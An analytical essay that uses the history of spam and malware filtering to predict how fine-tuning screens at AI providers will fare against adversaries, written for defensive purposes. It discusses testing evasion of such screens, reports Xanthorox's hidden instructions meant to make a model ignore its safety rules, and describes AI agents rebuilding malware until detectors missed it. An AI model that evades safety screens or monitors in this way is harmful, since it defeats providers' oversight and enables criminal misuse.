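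Biggio and colleagues tested malware detectors on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. They fixed the false positive rate at 0.5% and plotted the share of malicious files that each detector missed against the number of changes the attacker could make, from 0 to 50. Five to ten changes were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier, while a non-linear one took more. A test without any changes would not have revealed how few were needed to evade the linear classifier.

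Tests of a fine-tuning screen should plot how often an adversary gets through against the adversary's budget in attempts, money or working days. The tester would draw one curve for an adversary who sees only whether a job passes, another for one who also gets the category messages, and a third, the worst case, for one who has a full copy of the screen. If the adversary with a full copy gets through far more often than the other two, the screen depends heavily on secrecy, and a leak or a departing employee could make it ineffective.

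An evasion attempt should count as a success only if the resulting model performs the forbidden task well. Otherwise, useless models will count as successful evasions and make the screen look weaker than it is. The tester also has to keep the false positive rate fixed on a varied set of honest files, since a screen can always raise its detection rate by rejecting more files.

The provider should leave out a whole class of attack, such as backdoors, while it develops the screen, then test the screen on that class, and repeat this for each of the other classes. Holding out individual datasets is not enough when they all use the same kind of attack. The CIFR study tested on a held-out class on a small scale, with its held-out encodings.

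The provider should report the lowest detection rate for any attack alongside the average, because an adversary can choose the attack. But the lowest of several measured rates is partly due to chance. If an auditor's true detection rate were 56% for each of eight attacks, and the tester ran 20 audits of each, the lowest measured rate would average about 40%. An auditor that catches an attack in all 20 audits may also have a true detection rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The tester should therefore run a fresh set of audits on the attack that was caught least often, and use only those to estimate the worst case.

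## How spam and malware filters fared over twenty years

Spam and malware filters have been through many real rounds of the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. The filters improved a great deal, but spam stayed profitable, partly because sending a message costs almost nothing. Brand owners and credit card companies did some of the clearest damage to spammers' businesses by going after the bank accounts that spammers used to receive payments.

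### Word filters and added words

Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, recalls that early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple rules in an email program could catch. When spammers changed their subject lines, filters began to search the body of the message for telltale phrases. Spammers then disguised the phrases in ways that people could still read easily. Developers responded by making filters undo the disguises and count them as further evidence of spam.

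The next filters were statistical, and many used naive Bayes, like the one in Dalvi's experiment. Spammers added innocent words to outweigh the suspicious ones. Paul Graham, whose techniques the open-source filter SpamBayes used, doubted that this would help them much, because the most innocent words for any recipient include friends' names and terms from work, which a spammer doesn't know.

In 2004, Wittel and Wu tested whether adding words to spam would get it past two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. Random words worked against SpamBayes but not against CRM114. Better-chosen words were even more effective against SpamBayes but still failed against CRM114 (reviewed in Bhowmick and Hazarika, *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, 2016).

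Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining reduced the effect of ordinary words added to spam, and Bhowmick and Hazarika say the success of retraining made spammers abandon one disguise for the next. But a filter retrained on spam padded with ordinary words may learn to treat those words as signs of spam, and then block legitimate mail that contains them.

### Drift and the cost of a false positive

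Fawcett argued that researchers had made the problem too easy by treating it as sorting a fixed collection of texts. In real mailboxes, the amount of spam kept changing. One archive's weekly count varied widely around an average of 146 spam messages in 2002. Fawcett compared these counts with his own legitimate mail and estimated that spam's weekly share ranged from 67% to 99%. In another person's mailbox, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

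These swings matter because the two kinds of error have different costs. A missed spam message is a small annoyance, while a lost legitimate one can be a disaster. If $p$ is the share of mail that is spam, the weight that misses deserve in judging a filter is

$$\frac{p\,c_{\text{miss}}}{p\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}},$$

where $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{false}}$ are the costs of a miss and a false positive. If a false positive costs ten times as much as a miss, the weight is 0.04 when 32% of mail is spam and 0.47 when 90% is. The better of two filters on one day could therefore be the worse one a few weeks later.

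The content of spam also changed as spammers found new things to sell, even if they weren't trying to evade filters. In one week of 2002, words from a scam about Nigerian bank accounts suddenly became common. In April 2003, spammers flooded mailboxes with advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and within months few of the words specific to that campaign were useful for filtering.

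Fawcett expected spammers to eventually find a way around every new filter. He also predicted that designers would spend less time on learning algorithms and more on finding new things to measure. Both predictions came true over the next few years.

### Image spam

Spammers began putting their text into attached pictures, which text filters couldn't read. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the trick to 2005, while Biggio and colleagues date it to 2006. Both describe large volumes of this spam in 2006 and 2007.

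Filter designers first used optical character recognition to extract text from images, then passed it to their existing filters. They also stored signatures of known spam images to block copies. Spammers added random noise to each image, which hindered both methods. The noise resembled that in CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out spammers' programs.

Researchers then trained classifiers on the visual features of the images, without trying to read the text in them. These classifiers could accurately distinguish spam images from ordinary photographs and charts.

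Image spam later declined, but the cause is unclear. Biggio and colleagues think the visual classifiers may have contributed. They also point out that images took longer to generate than text and used more bandwidth, so spammers could send fewer messages. Imitating photographs would have made the files even larger.

It is also unclear how common image spam was. Bhowmick and Hazarika write that up to 85% of spam consisted of images until 2010, but this figure is probably unreliable. They cite a paper from 2008, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the decline in image spam that Biggio and colleagues describe.

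### From the message to the sender

A spammer can easily rewrite a message but needs a machine to send it. Some early attempts to block senders were crude. In 2002, after spammers found many unprotected mail servers in Asia, a few internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries. Blacklists of individual network addresses were more precise, but spammers responded by sending through botnets, networks of other people's computers infected with malware.

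Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, observed the Storm botnet from the inside by running some of the machines that relayed its orders. Of the 40,864 sending machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a public blacklist. About three quarters of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders, and the blacklist added the rest a median of 1.5 hours later. More than three quarters of the machines that never appeared on the list had never reported a successful delivery.

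The blacklist was fast and missed few machines that sent a lot of spam. But it could protect only the mail systems that used it, and many smaller systems seemed to have no effective defence against spam.

Receiving servers can also use authentication to check whether a message comes from the internet domain it names, so that a domain can acquire a good or bad reputation. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail.

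Users' reports also help, because when many people mark a message as spam, the filter can look for others like it (*The Economics of Spam*, Conversable Economist blog, 2012). A large provider, unlike a single recipient, sees the same campaign arrive in thousands of mailboxes. Reiley and Rao's working paper, also titled *The Economics of Spam* (2012), says that such economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few providers.

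Some unwanted mail is almost impossible to recognise from its content. If a spammer forges a stranger's address as the sender, mail servers that reject the spam may send their error messages to the stranger. Bhowmick and Hazarika describe a test of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages, in which these misdirected notices made up about 1% of the spam. The filters caught 98% of spam overall but misclassified nearly all the notices. This is understandable because each notice is a normal message from a legitimate server, except that the recipient never sent the original email.

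By 2008, the combined defences of the big webmail services were very good. Kanich and colleagues had the Storm botnet send its pharmacy advertisements to their own test accounts. About one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter on more permissive settings let through about one in 760. These figures come from one campaign over a short period, so they don't show which service was generally best.

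### What 350 million messages earned

The main purpose of the Storm study was to measure how often spam leads to a sale. Kanich and colleagues changed the links in some of the botnet's messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. They counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page, and took no payment details. These are the results for 26 days:

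| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The spam produced one sale per 12.4 million messages. The 28 sales, all but one for male-enhancement products, would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the full campaign would have earned around $7,000 a day. If the spam had been sent continuously for a year, it would have earned about $3.5 million.

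Kanich and colleagues call this extrapolation dangerous because the sample is so small. With only 28 sales, the annual figure has a 95% interval of about $2.3 million to $5.1 million from chance alone, even if the campaign was typical in every other way. They also warn against applying the rates to other kinds of spam. Storm's messages to spread its malware, for example, succeeded much more often. One campaign got one recipient in about 265,000 to run the program, and another got one in about 178,000.

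Most visitors to the pharmacy probably had weaker filters than Gmail's or opened the message in a junk folder. Visits amounted to 0.003% of the addresses targeted, while Gmail let 0.0068% of messages into the inbox. If every recipient had used Gmail, nearly half of those who saw the advertisement in their inbox would have had to click on it, which is hardly believable. The best filters could therefore become nearly perfect without eliminating the spammers' income, as long as enough people had poor ones.

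Profits were probably thin. The campaign earned about $8 per million addresses, while the going price for sending spam was a little under $80 per million. A merchant who paid that price would have lost money, so Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were advertising the drugs themselves. The researchers conclude that spammers may be economically vulnerable to new defences.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. Spammers have no reason to care about their victims' losses. If a filter blocks half of the messages that used to get through, a spammer can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues write that content filters did force spammers to send more.

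The total volume of spam is hard to know. Kanich and colleagues cite an Ironport estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day, and Bhowmick and Hazarika cite a 2014 Cyberoam estimate of 54 billion. Both companies sold security products and counted the spam they could see. The difference may reflect a real decline, different customers or different counting methods.

### Three banks

A spammer who sells goods needs a website, a way to take card payments and a way to deliver parcels, as well as a way to send email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the step in this process where spammers had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and made over 100 purchases of drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software.

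Most of the sites belonged to affiliate programs. In these programs, a central business provides the shop, the goods and the card processing, and pays independent spammers a commission, typically 30% to 50% of the sales they bring in. Thousands of websites can therefore depend on the same merchant account, the bank account that lets a shop take card payments.

Levchenko and colleagues obtained bank details for 76 purchases and found only 13 banks. They then weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, assuming that all shops in one program used the same bank. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, accounted for more than 60%.

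Other steps were concentrated too. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain in minutes for as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies offered web hosting. A new merchant account, however, took days or weeks to arrange, and banks often held back part of a merchant's revenue in case of later claims. The researchers kept buying for another four months. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the study.

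Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautions that closing these banks would not end spam, since a significant part of it sells nothing directly and spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. But it also reports an early success, in which the parent company of one bank confirmed that it had stopped working with the customer in question.

### Pressure on payments

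Levchenko's team suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Instead, in 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods, and brand owners began making test purchases to identify merchant accounts. The brand owners then complained to the card companies, which could fine the sellers' banks.

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs through this period. They recorded what happened after a merchant account disappeared, and compared accounts that had received a complaint with those that had not. In the table, "no sale" means none of the researchers' later purchases from the program succeeded.

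| Type of program | Complaint? | Accounts | Next sale through same bank | Next sale through new bank | No sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | No | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy | Yes | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software | No | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Pharmacies usually had to find another bank after a complaint, but complaints did not make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers stopped more often after complaints, though only 16 of their accounts received any. In November 2011, a major software company pursued every program selling pirated software and each new account they opened. One program told its spammers that its bank had "stopped working" and that it was closing until it found another. A participant on an underground forum wrote that all such programs had closed.

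Some of this disruption came from an unrelated banking crisis, in which a Latvian bank that several software programs used got into trouble at about the same time. But the forum posts and the many refused orders make it likely that the complaints did serious damage.

A blocked message costs the spammer almost nothing, but a program that lost its merchant account could also lose the money the bank was holding back, in many cases over $1 million. Identifying the account took a purchase of a few tens of dollars.

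The merchants adapted by screening customers to keep out test buyers. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers, and others asked for a photo of an identity document or a prescription. This gave the merchants a false positive problem, because many genuine buyers gave up. After one program began demanding photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

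Two software sellers also adapted by dropping the complaining company's products, which let them keep their banks. Some pharmacies disguised what they were selling, although this exposed their banks to larger fines. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct business code, but in the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a wrong one. Software sellers that tried other payment methods, including PayPal and Bitcoin, did not attract enough buyers to survive.

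Pressure on sellers' banks did not end the counterfeit trade. WUSF (2016) reported that McCoy had traced 97% of the counterfeit luxury trade he examined to three large Chinese banks. When Visa complained, the banks closed the accounts, but the sellers soon returned, often at the same bank. Visa's fines ranged from $5,000 to $200,000, but the banks also gave Visa access to a huge market. A USENIX (2016) summary of a talk by McCoy describes card processing services that specialise in surviving complaints and had become essential to online counterfeiters.

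The IACC, an anti-counterfeiting trade body, says on its *RogueBlock* page that the program has closed over 5,000 merchant accounts since 2012, affecting more than 200,000 websites. These figures measure the program's activity, but nobody can tell how much trade it prevented without knowing how many sellers reopened.

### Charging the sender

Spam earns so little per message that a tiny charge for sending email should make it unprofitable. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned $8 per million addresses, so a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have exceeded its revenue. An ordinary person who sent 100 emails a day would have paid a tenth of a cent a day.

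Collecting such small payments from every sender would be difficult, so most proposals asked for computing time instead. Under proof of work, which Dwork and Naor suggested in 1992, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle that takes effort but whose answer is easy to check. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical POW Exchange* (2007) summarised the objections to requiring the same work for every message. Spammers control hundreds of thousands of infected computers and can make them do the work at their owners' expense. Mailing lists would have to do as much work as a spammer with the same number of recipients.

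Laurie and Clayton found in 2004 that no level of puzzle difficulty would stop spammers without also stopping some legitimate senders. A puzzle hard enough to reduce spam would have limited each computer to about 250 messages a day. The median legitimate sender sent around 90, but 1.56% sent more than 250 and could not have continued to do so.

Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring senders to solve a computational puzzle, which might take an hour, only for messages that a spam filter flagged. With a filter that was right 99.9% of the time, legitimate mail would need an average of 3.6 seconds of computing per message, while a spammer could send only 24 messages a day from each machine. Ten million machines could then send 240 million messages a day (the proposal mistakenly gives 24 million), which is 500 times fewer than Ironport's estimate for 2008.

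The proposal also makes false positives less harmful. A filter that blocks a legitimate message may lose it, whereas under this scheme the sender could still deliver it after an hour's work. But the scheme depends on the filter's accuracy, which would drop once spammers changed their messages to avoid the puzzle. If the filter were 95% accurate, a spammer would do only about 20 times as much work per message as an honest sender.

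Any proof-of-work scheme for email needs most of the world's mail servers to change how they communicate, and the first to change would get little benefit. Mail providers never widely adopted proof of work, but each could install a better filter without anyone else's cooperation. Payment pressure had a similar advantage because it needed only a few card companies and brand owners to act.

### Malware and the rule that the file must run

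Malware detectors developed in a similar way to spam filters. Early detectors used signatures that analysts extracted from known malicious files. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that signatures are tedious to extract and that attackers have many ways to change a file so that it no longer matches. Security companies therefore added detectors that learn from examples and may recognise files nobody has analysed. Signatures are still useful as a fast first check for known malware, and the slower learned detectors check the remaining files.

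Learned detectors differ in what they measure. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, looks for features such as the permissions an app requests and the network addresses in its code, and gives each a weight. MalConv uses a neural network to read the raw bytes of a Windows program, so nobody has to choose the features.

Malware writers have less freedom than spammers because an altered malicious file must still run and do its harm, while a disguised spam message only has to make sense to a reader. For instance, removing a suspicious permission from an Android app causes an error if the app uses that permission. Li and colleagues conclude that successful evasion depends largely on how much an attacker can change without breaking the program.

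The tests on malicious PDF files described earlier showed that this rule makes evasion harder but far from impossible. Li and colleagues found no defence that works against every kind of attack. Training a detector on simulated attacks helps only if the defender can find the most powerful ones, and no theory guarantees that a detector that withstands those will also withstand other attacks.

The rule also affects how to read evasion studies. If researchers alter only the numbers a detector receives and never run the resulting file, they may count evasions that no attacker could carry out. Checking a file takes an analyst or a sandbox, an isolated computer where the program can run safely.

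### How detectors age

Many malware studies assume that training and test files come from the same distribution, which Li and colleagues call a strong assumption. Researchers can easily satisfy it in an experiment by shuffling several years of files and splitting them at random, but the result can be misleading. Because malware comes in families of related programs, a random split leaves most test files with close relatives in the training data, and some of those relatives may be newer than the test file. In use, however, a detector has to classify files from families that appeared after it was trained.

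In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues tested three Android malware detectors, including Drebin, on about 129,000 apps from three years, always training on older apps and testing on newer ones. Earlier papers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. Under realistic conditions, the detectors did much worse, and their performance tended to decline as the test apps got newer. Unrealistic proportions of malware in the test data had also inflated earlier results.

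Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it needs new labels. Li and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky, which counted 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020, or about 91,000 a day. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, labeling them all would take about 950 people. Companies therefore have to rely on automatic labels for most files and send only some to analysts. Active learning, which OpenAI also used for its moderation classifier, can help choose which files analysts label.

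Behavioural analysis is meant to keep malware detectors accurate for longer by measuring what a program does when it runs, such as the changes it makes to a computer's settings. Rewriting a file without changing its behaviour may fool a detector that reads the code, but it should not affect one that monitors the running program. Behaviour also tends to change less than code from one version to the next. Ransomware, for example, has to encrypt files in every version. But running each file takes more time than reading it, and a short test may end before the program does anything harmful.

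The statistics on malware are as hard to interpret as those on spam. Kaspersky's count rose by 54% between 2018 and 2020, which could mean more attackers, more variants of the same programs or better detection. Li and colleagues write that millions of new examples appear every day, many times more than the Kaspersky figures they cite.

A more serious problem is that both the counts and the test collections record as malware only what someone has noticed. Recipients can see and report spam that gets past a filter, but malware that gets past a detector may stay hidden for years. If a test collection labels that malware as harmless, a detector that misses it is scored as correct, and retraining on the same label teaches the detector to keep missing it.

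## What the spam and malware record predicts for fine-tuning screens

A harmful dataset that gets past a fine-tuning screen is more like undetected malware than missed spam, because the dataset has no recipient to complain about it. How much a provider can learn from spam and malware filters depends on differences like this.

| | Spam | Malware | Fine-tuning misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tens of billions of messages a day | Hundreds of thousands of new malicious files a day | Unpublished, but tiny by comparison |
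| Value of one success | Under a thousandth of a cent per address | From almost nothing to a large ransom | A model that can answer any number of requests |
| Harm of one miss | Usually a small annoyance | From one slow computer to a crippled company | Often little, but possibly very great |
| Attacker's feedback | Fast and nearly free | Fast and nearly free | One verdict per job |
| Defender's feedback | Complaints within hours | Days to years | Whatever the provider's own monitoring finds |
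| Labelled failures | Plentiful | Many, but incomplete | Almost none |
| Time for each decision | Well under a second | Seconds on a user's computer, longer in a laboratory | Hours |
| What the defender can inspect | The message, its sender and similar messages to other people | The file and what it does when it runs | The dataset, the model before and after training, the account and all later use |

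Microsoft gave a rough idea of the number of fine-tuning jobs when it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, writing that "hundreds of customers" had used fine-tuned versions of them. Even if each customer ran a job every day, there would be fewer daily jobs than emails arriving at a medium-sized company.

### The provider's disadvantages

A filter that blocks 99% of spam cuts a spammer's income by 99%, which may be enough to end the campaign. A fine-tuning screen with the same detection rate also cuts the number of harmful models by 99%, but one model may be all an adversary needs. If a provider receives 100 adversarial jobs in a year and has a 99% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

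Many people can also use the results of one successful attack. Biggio and Roli describe phishing kits, which let unskilled criminals run attacks that someone else designed. The owner of a harmful fine-tuned model could similarly sell access to it.

Providers also get few chances to learn from their mistakes. Biggio and Roli describe a reactive arms race, in which attackers get past a defence and its designers then study the new attack and respond. The designers need an example of the attack to study, and almost every spam message that got past a filter provided one. Fawcett describes SpamCop, a service that collected enough spam reports from users to chart surges in spam.

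A provider would have trouble finding the adversarial jobs that got past its screen. In the earlier example with 100,000 jobs, the auditing agent missed 44 adversarial ones. A random sample of 1,000 passed jobs would contain none of these about 64% of the time, so even a perfect second check of the sample would usually find nothing. The provider therefore has to create most of its labelled failures by attacking its own screen, and these cover only the attacks that its testers think of.

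Fine-tuning screens also face a low base rate, which mail services never did. In the research collections that Fawcett cites, between 16.6% and 88.2% of messages were spam. Even at the lowest share, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would be right about 95% of the messages it flagged. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were adversarial, a screen with the same rates would be right about only 8% of the jobs it flagged. A fine-tuning provider therefore needs more evidence before it acts against a customer than a mail service needs before it sends a message to a junk folder.

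### The provider's advantages

The provider has the time to gather that evidence. At Ironport's estimate of 120 billion spam messages a day, one second of computing per message would keep about 1.4 million processors busy. A provider with 10,000 jobs a month would need about 14 processors to spend an hour of computing on each.

False positives also do less damage in fine-tuning screens than in spam filters. Fawcett cites Ken Schneider of the mail-filtering company BrightMail, who argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to search their spam folders for it. A customer whose training job fails finds out immediately and still has the data. The main harm is delay, so a provider can accept more false positives than a mail service could, as long as someone answers appeals quickly.

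A provider that hosts a fine-tuned model can switch it off if screening missed something harmful, whereas a mail service can't take back a message that someone has already read. This is perhaps the provider's greatest advantage. If monitoring has a 10% chance of discovering the misuse each day, a harmful model will last ten days on average. That would ruin a business that sells monthly subscriptions to the model, but it would hardly affect someone who needs one afternoon of help with a weapon. For that kind of adversary, testing the model before release matters much more than monitoring it afterwards.

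### Known cases of misuse

No provider seems to have published a confirmed case of a customer getting harmful data past its screen and then misusing the resulting model. The closest public case is Xanthorox, a chatbot that its developer announced in October 2024 and later advertised on criminal forums for $300 a month. The developer said it ran on custom models and private servers.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the chatbot Xanthorox for the security company Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The chatbot wrote competent malicious code but had no information about recent software vulnerabilities and could not reach the internet. When they asked for its hidden instructions, it readily supplied them, and much of the text was meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. It also summarised its fine-tuning data, which seemed to serve the same purpose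 and to give the chatbot a flirtatious personality. When they asked what model it was, its answer was Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's servers.

If all of this is true, someone used a commercial fine-tuning service to weaken a model's refusals and then sold the result. But the only evidence of fine-tuning is the chatbot's own account. A model cannot normally look up its training examples, and this one could have invented a plausible summary from its instructions. Getting the same answer several times does not rule this out, because the instructions were the same each time. Sancho and colleagues also thought that Xanthorox might use several models.

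Google said that Xanthorox had been "accessing our models" in violation of its policies, but did not say whether any of those models were fine-tuned. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the service relies on jailbroken commercial models. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google disabled the accounts and developer projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

Other criminal services provide weaker evidence. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found no convincing example of a home-made criminal model at the end of 2025. Sellers mostly used jailbreaks and custom instructions, with some "targeted fine-tuning" of commercial models, but the report does not identify a particular training job. One free tool, KawaiiGPT, passed requests to models such as DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2.

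An earlier criminal chatbot, WormGPT, probably did involve fine-tuning, as its creator claimed. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it appeared in July 2023 and was reportedly a version of GPT-J, a small open model. Anyone can train GPT-J on their own computer, so no provider's screen could have stopped this.

The shortage of cases could mean that screens work, that misuse is rare or that nobody notices it. The criminal market suggests that rarity is at least part of the explanation, because a jailbreak is cheaper than a training job and seems to satisfy most buyers. If providers make their models much harder to jailbreak, fine-tuning will become more attractive, and screens that have encountered little misuse so far may encounter more.

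### Fixed content filters will decay

The spam and malware record firmly supports the prediction that an unchanging content filter will become less effective. The decline requires only that adversaries can tell when they have failed and can easily change their data. How fast it will happen is much less certain, because spammers sent millions of messages and could see the results quickly, while a fine-tuning adversary may wait hours for a single result.

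Attacks can also become less effective over time. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing methods that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open models. A provider that introduces a new base model may therefore disrupt some attacks unintentionally. But Li and colleagues also found that how well a defence works depends on the model, so the provider needs to retest its screen after every change of base model.

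Nobody outside the providers can check this prediction directly, because no provider publishes its detection rate over time. OpenAI scheduled its older text-moderation models for removal in October 2025 and recommended omni-moderation instead, which shows that it replaces its classifiers but not that the old ones had become less effective. Omni-moderation dates from September 2024. If OpenAI's internal screen is equally old, adversaries have had two years to learn about it.

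Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Attackers used to need time and skilled labour to get past a new detection rule, and Anthropic thinks that automation is shifting the burden back to defenders.

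Phishing filters have also lost some clues. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that people used to recognise fraudulent messages by their poor grammar and awkward phrasing, which language models can now largely remove. Adversaries could use the same models to revise training data, but they would still need another upload for each test against a private screen.

### Identity, history and behaviour will count for more

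Mail services gave more weight to senders because spammers could change a message more easily than they could build a good reputation. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, so this prediction is also fairly firm. As of late 2026, the companies' accounts of how they investigate misuse mostly agree with it, though few are specifically about fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

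HONESTCUE, a malware family that Google Threat Intelligence Group found in September 2025, shows why it helps to compare files from the same source. The malware asks Gemini for code and runs it. Google's analysts judged that the request would probably not look malicious by itself. They learned more from the set of samples, which differed by small steps and all came from one submitter on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. They inferred that a single person or small group was developing the malware and perhaps testing whether antivirus products detected it. A series of slightly different training files from one account could be just as revealing.

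Adversaries can respond by keeping their account histories short. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation and then abandoned it. Switching accounts this way would be harder in a fine-tuning service that requires payment or a record of previous use.

A stolen account is a more serious problem, because the thief benefits from the owner's good history. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals spent about three weeks using a company's stolen API key, the credential that lets a program call a model. If such a key allowed fine-tuning, the provider would see an established customer uploading a new dataset. Spammers got around blacklists in much the same way, by sending mail from other people's infected computers. A provider therefore needs to check for sudden changes in an account's behaviour even if it knows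 who owns the account.

### Vetted access

The prediction that providers will narrow access for unknown customers is weaker, because it depends on business decisions as well as misuse. Mail services could demand more from bulk senders without losing their own users, but a fine-tuning provider that turns away unknown customers loses business, so it may prefer to accept some risk.

OpenAI tried vetted access when it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its reasoning model o4-mini to "verified organizations" (*Fine-tuning updates*). In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a method for grading the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The file need not contain example answers, so a moderation classifier has less to check and the customer's identity becomes more useful evidence.

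The check was light. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* reports that someone on the account had to upload photos of their identity document and face, and that approval was immediate. It adds that OpenAI might also require a certain level of past spending, but $1,000 was enough to reach the highest tier. This kind of check identifies the customer and makes a banned account harder to replace, but it doesn't establish what the model is for.

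OpenAI also offered half-price training to customers who shared their datasets. It said this could help improve its future models. Shared files could also help a provider learn what legitimate data looks like, if the terms allowed this use. The scheme did not last long, since OpenAI later scheduled fine-tuned versions of o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026.

Two large providers have since narrowed access to fine-tuning. OpenAI's wind-down excluded newcomers first, and Microsoft limited its extension for GPT-4o to existing customers, giving others until 31 March 2026 to start. These restrictions are poor evidence for the prediction from the spam record, though they appear to match it, because both companies would probably have restricted access even if nobody had misused fine-tuning. OpenAI attributed its decision to better base models, and Microsoft was extending the life of older ones.

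Thinking Machines, by contrast, announced in December 2025 that Tinker no longer had a waitlist and that "everybody" could use it, including to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. Because Tinker trains open-weight models, a customer it rejected could train the same model elsewhere. A provider that offered fine-tuning on its best closed model would be a better test of the prediction, because strangers could do more damage with that model and the provider would have more reason to keep them out.

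### Costs outside the classifier

The disruption of spammers' bank accounts suggests that a model provider can do more against an adversary by disrupting the adversary's business than by making a screening classifier slightly more accurate. This inference is fairly sound for adversaries who sell access to harmful models. Xanthorox accepted only cryptocurrency, so card companies had little power over it, but it still depended on companies such as Google for its models. A model provider can therefore have the influence over such a seller that a bank had over a pharmacy advertised through spam.

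Ciancaglini and Sancho found that the market had consolidated around a few lasting services, most of which relied on commercial models. Closing one service's accounts could therefore affect many of its customers. They also describe revoking an API key as a kill switch for malware that depends on a commercial model.

The threat of losing access may have limited Xanthorox before Google acted. Xanthorox's terms banned phishing sites, and Sancho and colleagues suspect that it lacked internet access because that would have attracted Google's attention. This is plausible, but the chatbot's interface had an option for internet access that returned an error, so the developer may have tried to add it and failed.

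Brand owners found spammers' banks by making test purchases, and Sancho and colleagues learned about Xanthorox's models by questioning the chatbot. Providers could regularly question chatbots sold to criminals. This would reveal some harmful models that had passed every screen and give providers the labelled failures they lack.

Closing accounts might not keep a service offline for long. Xanthorox used several companies' products, so its developer could switch suppliers, as many pharmacies switched banks. No public measure exists of how much business Xanthorox lost. The prediction is also weak for an adversary who wants a model for private use. That person has no customers to lose and no advertisement for an investigator to find, so the provider has to rely on its screen and on monitoring.

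### The case against the comparison

The history of spam may be a poor guide to screening fine-tuning data. Spammers used misspellings and pictures of text that people could read but filters could not, and modern language models can read both. A provider can also screen the data with a much better model than the one it is training. OpenAI, for example, recommends GPT-5.6 Sol on its deprecations page as a replacement for several older models, while its remaining fine-tuning customers train models such as GPT-4.1.

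The best guard models already catch about 95% of plainly harmful text in some tests, and auditing agents can question the trained model too. There is also no sign that evading fine-tuning screens has become a large industry, as evading spam filters did. On this view, the problem should shrink as the provider's models improve, and we can learn little from twenty years of tricks with words and pictures.

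This is a good reason not to expect as much evasion as with spam, or for it to develop as fast. But unlike a spam message, a training example doesn't have to be understood by a person to work, because it only has to change a model's weights. A reader can understand every word of a dataset and still not know what training on it will do. Subliminal learning is the clearest example, and the frontier models that Chen and colleagues tested were poor at predicting the effects of training even on more ordinary data. Screens that understand text better therefore remove the gap that spammers exploited, but they only partly close the gap between reading data and knowing what a model will learn from it.

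Testing the trained model addresses this second gap more directly, though it still depends on finding the right prompts. Spam filters had no real equivalent. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that a defence at one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from other stages, so a provider should be wary of relying on a single check, even a very good one.

Even a language model that could read training data perfectly would not be able to establish what a customer intends, since the same insecure code can be used to teach a class or to carry out an attack. The provider would still have to consider who uploaded the file and how they use the model, so the predictions about identity and outside costs would still hold.
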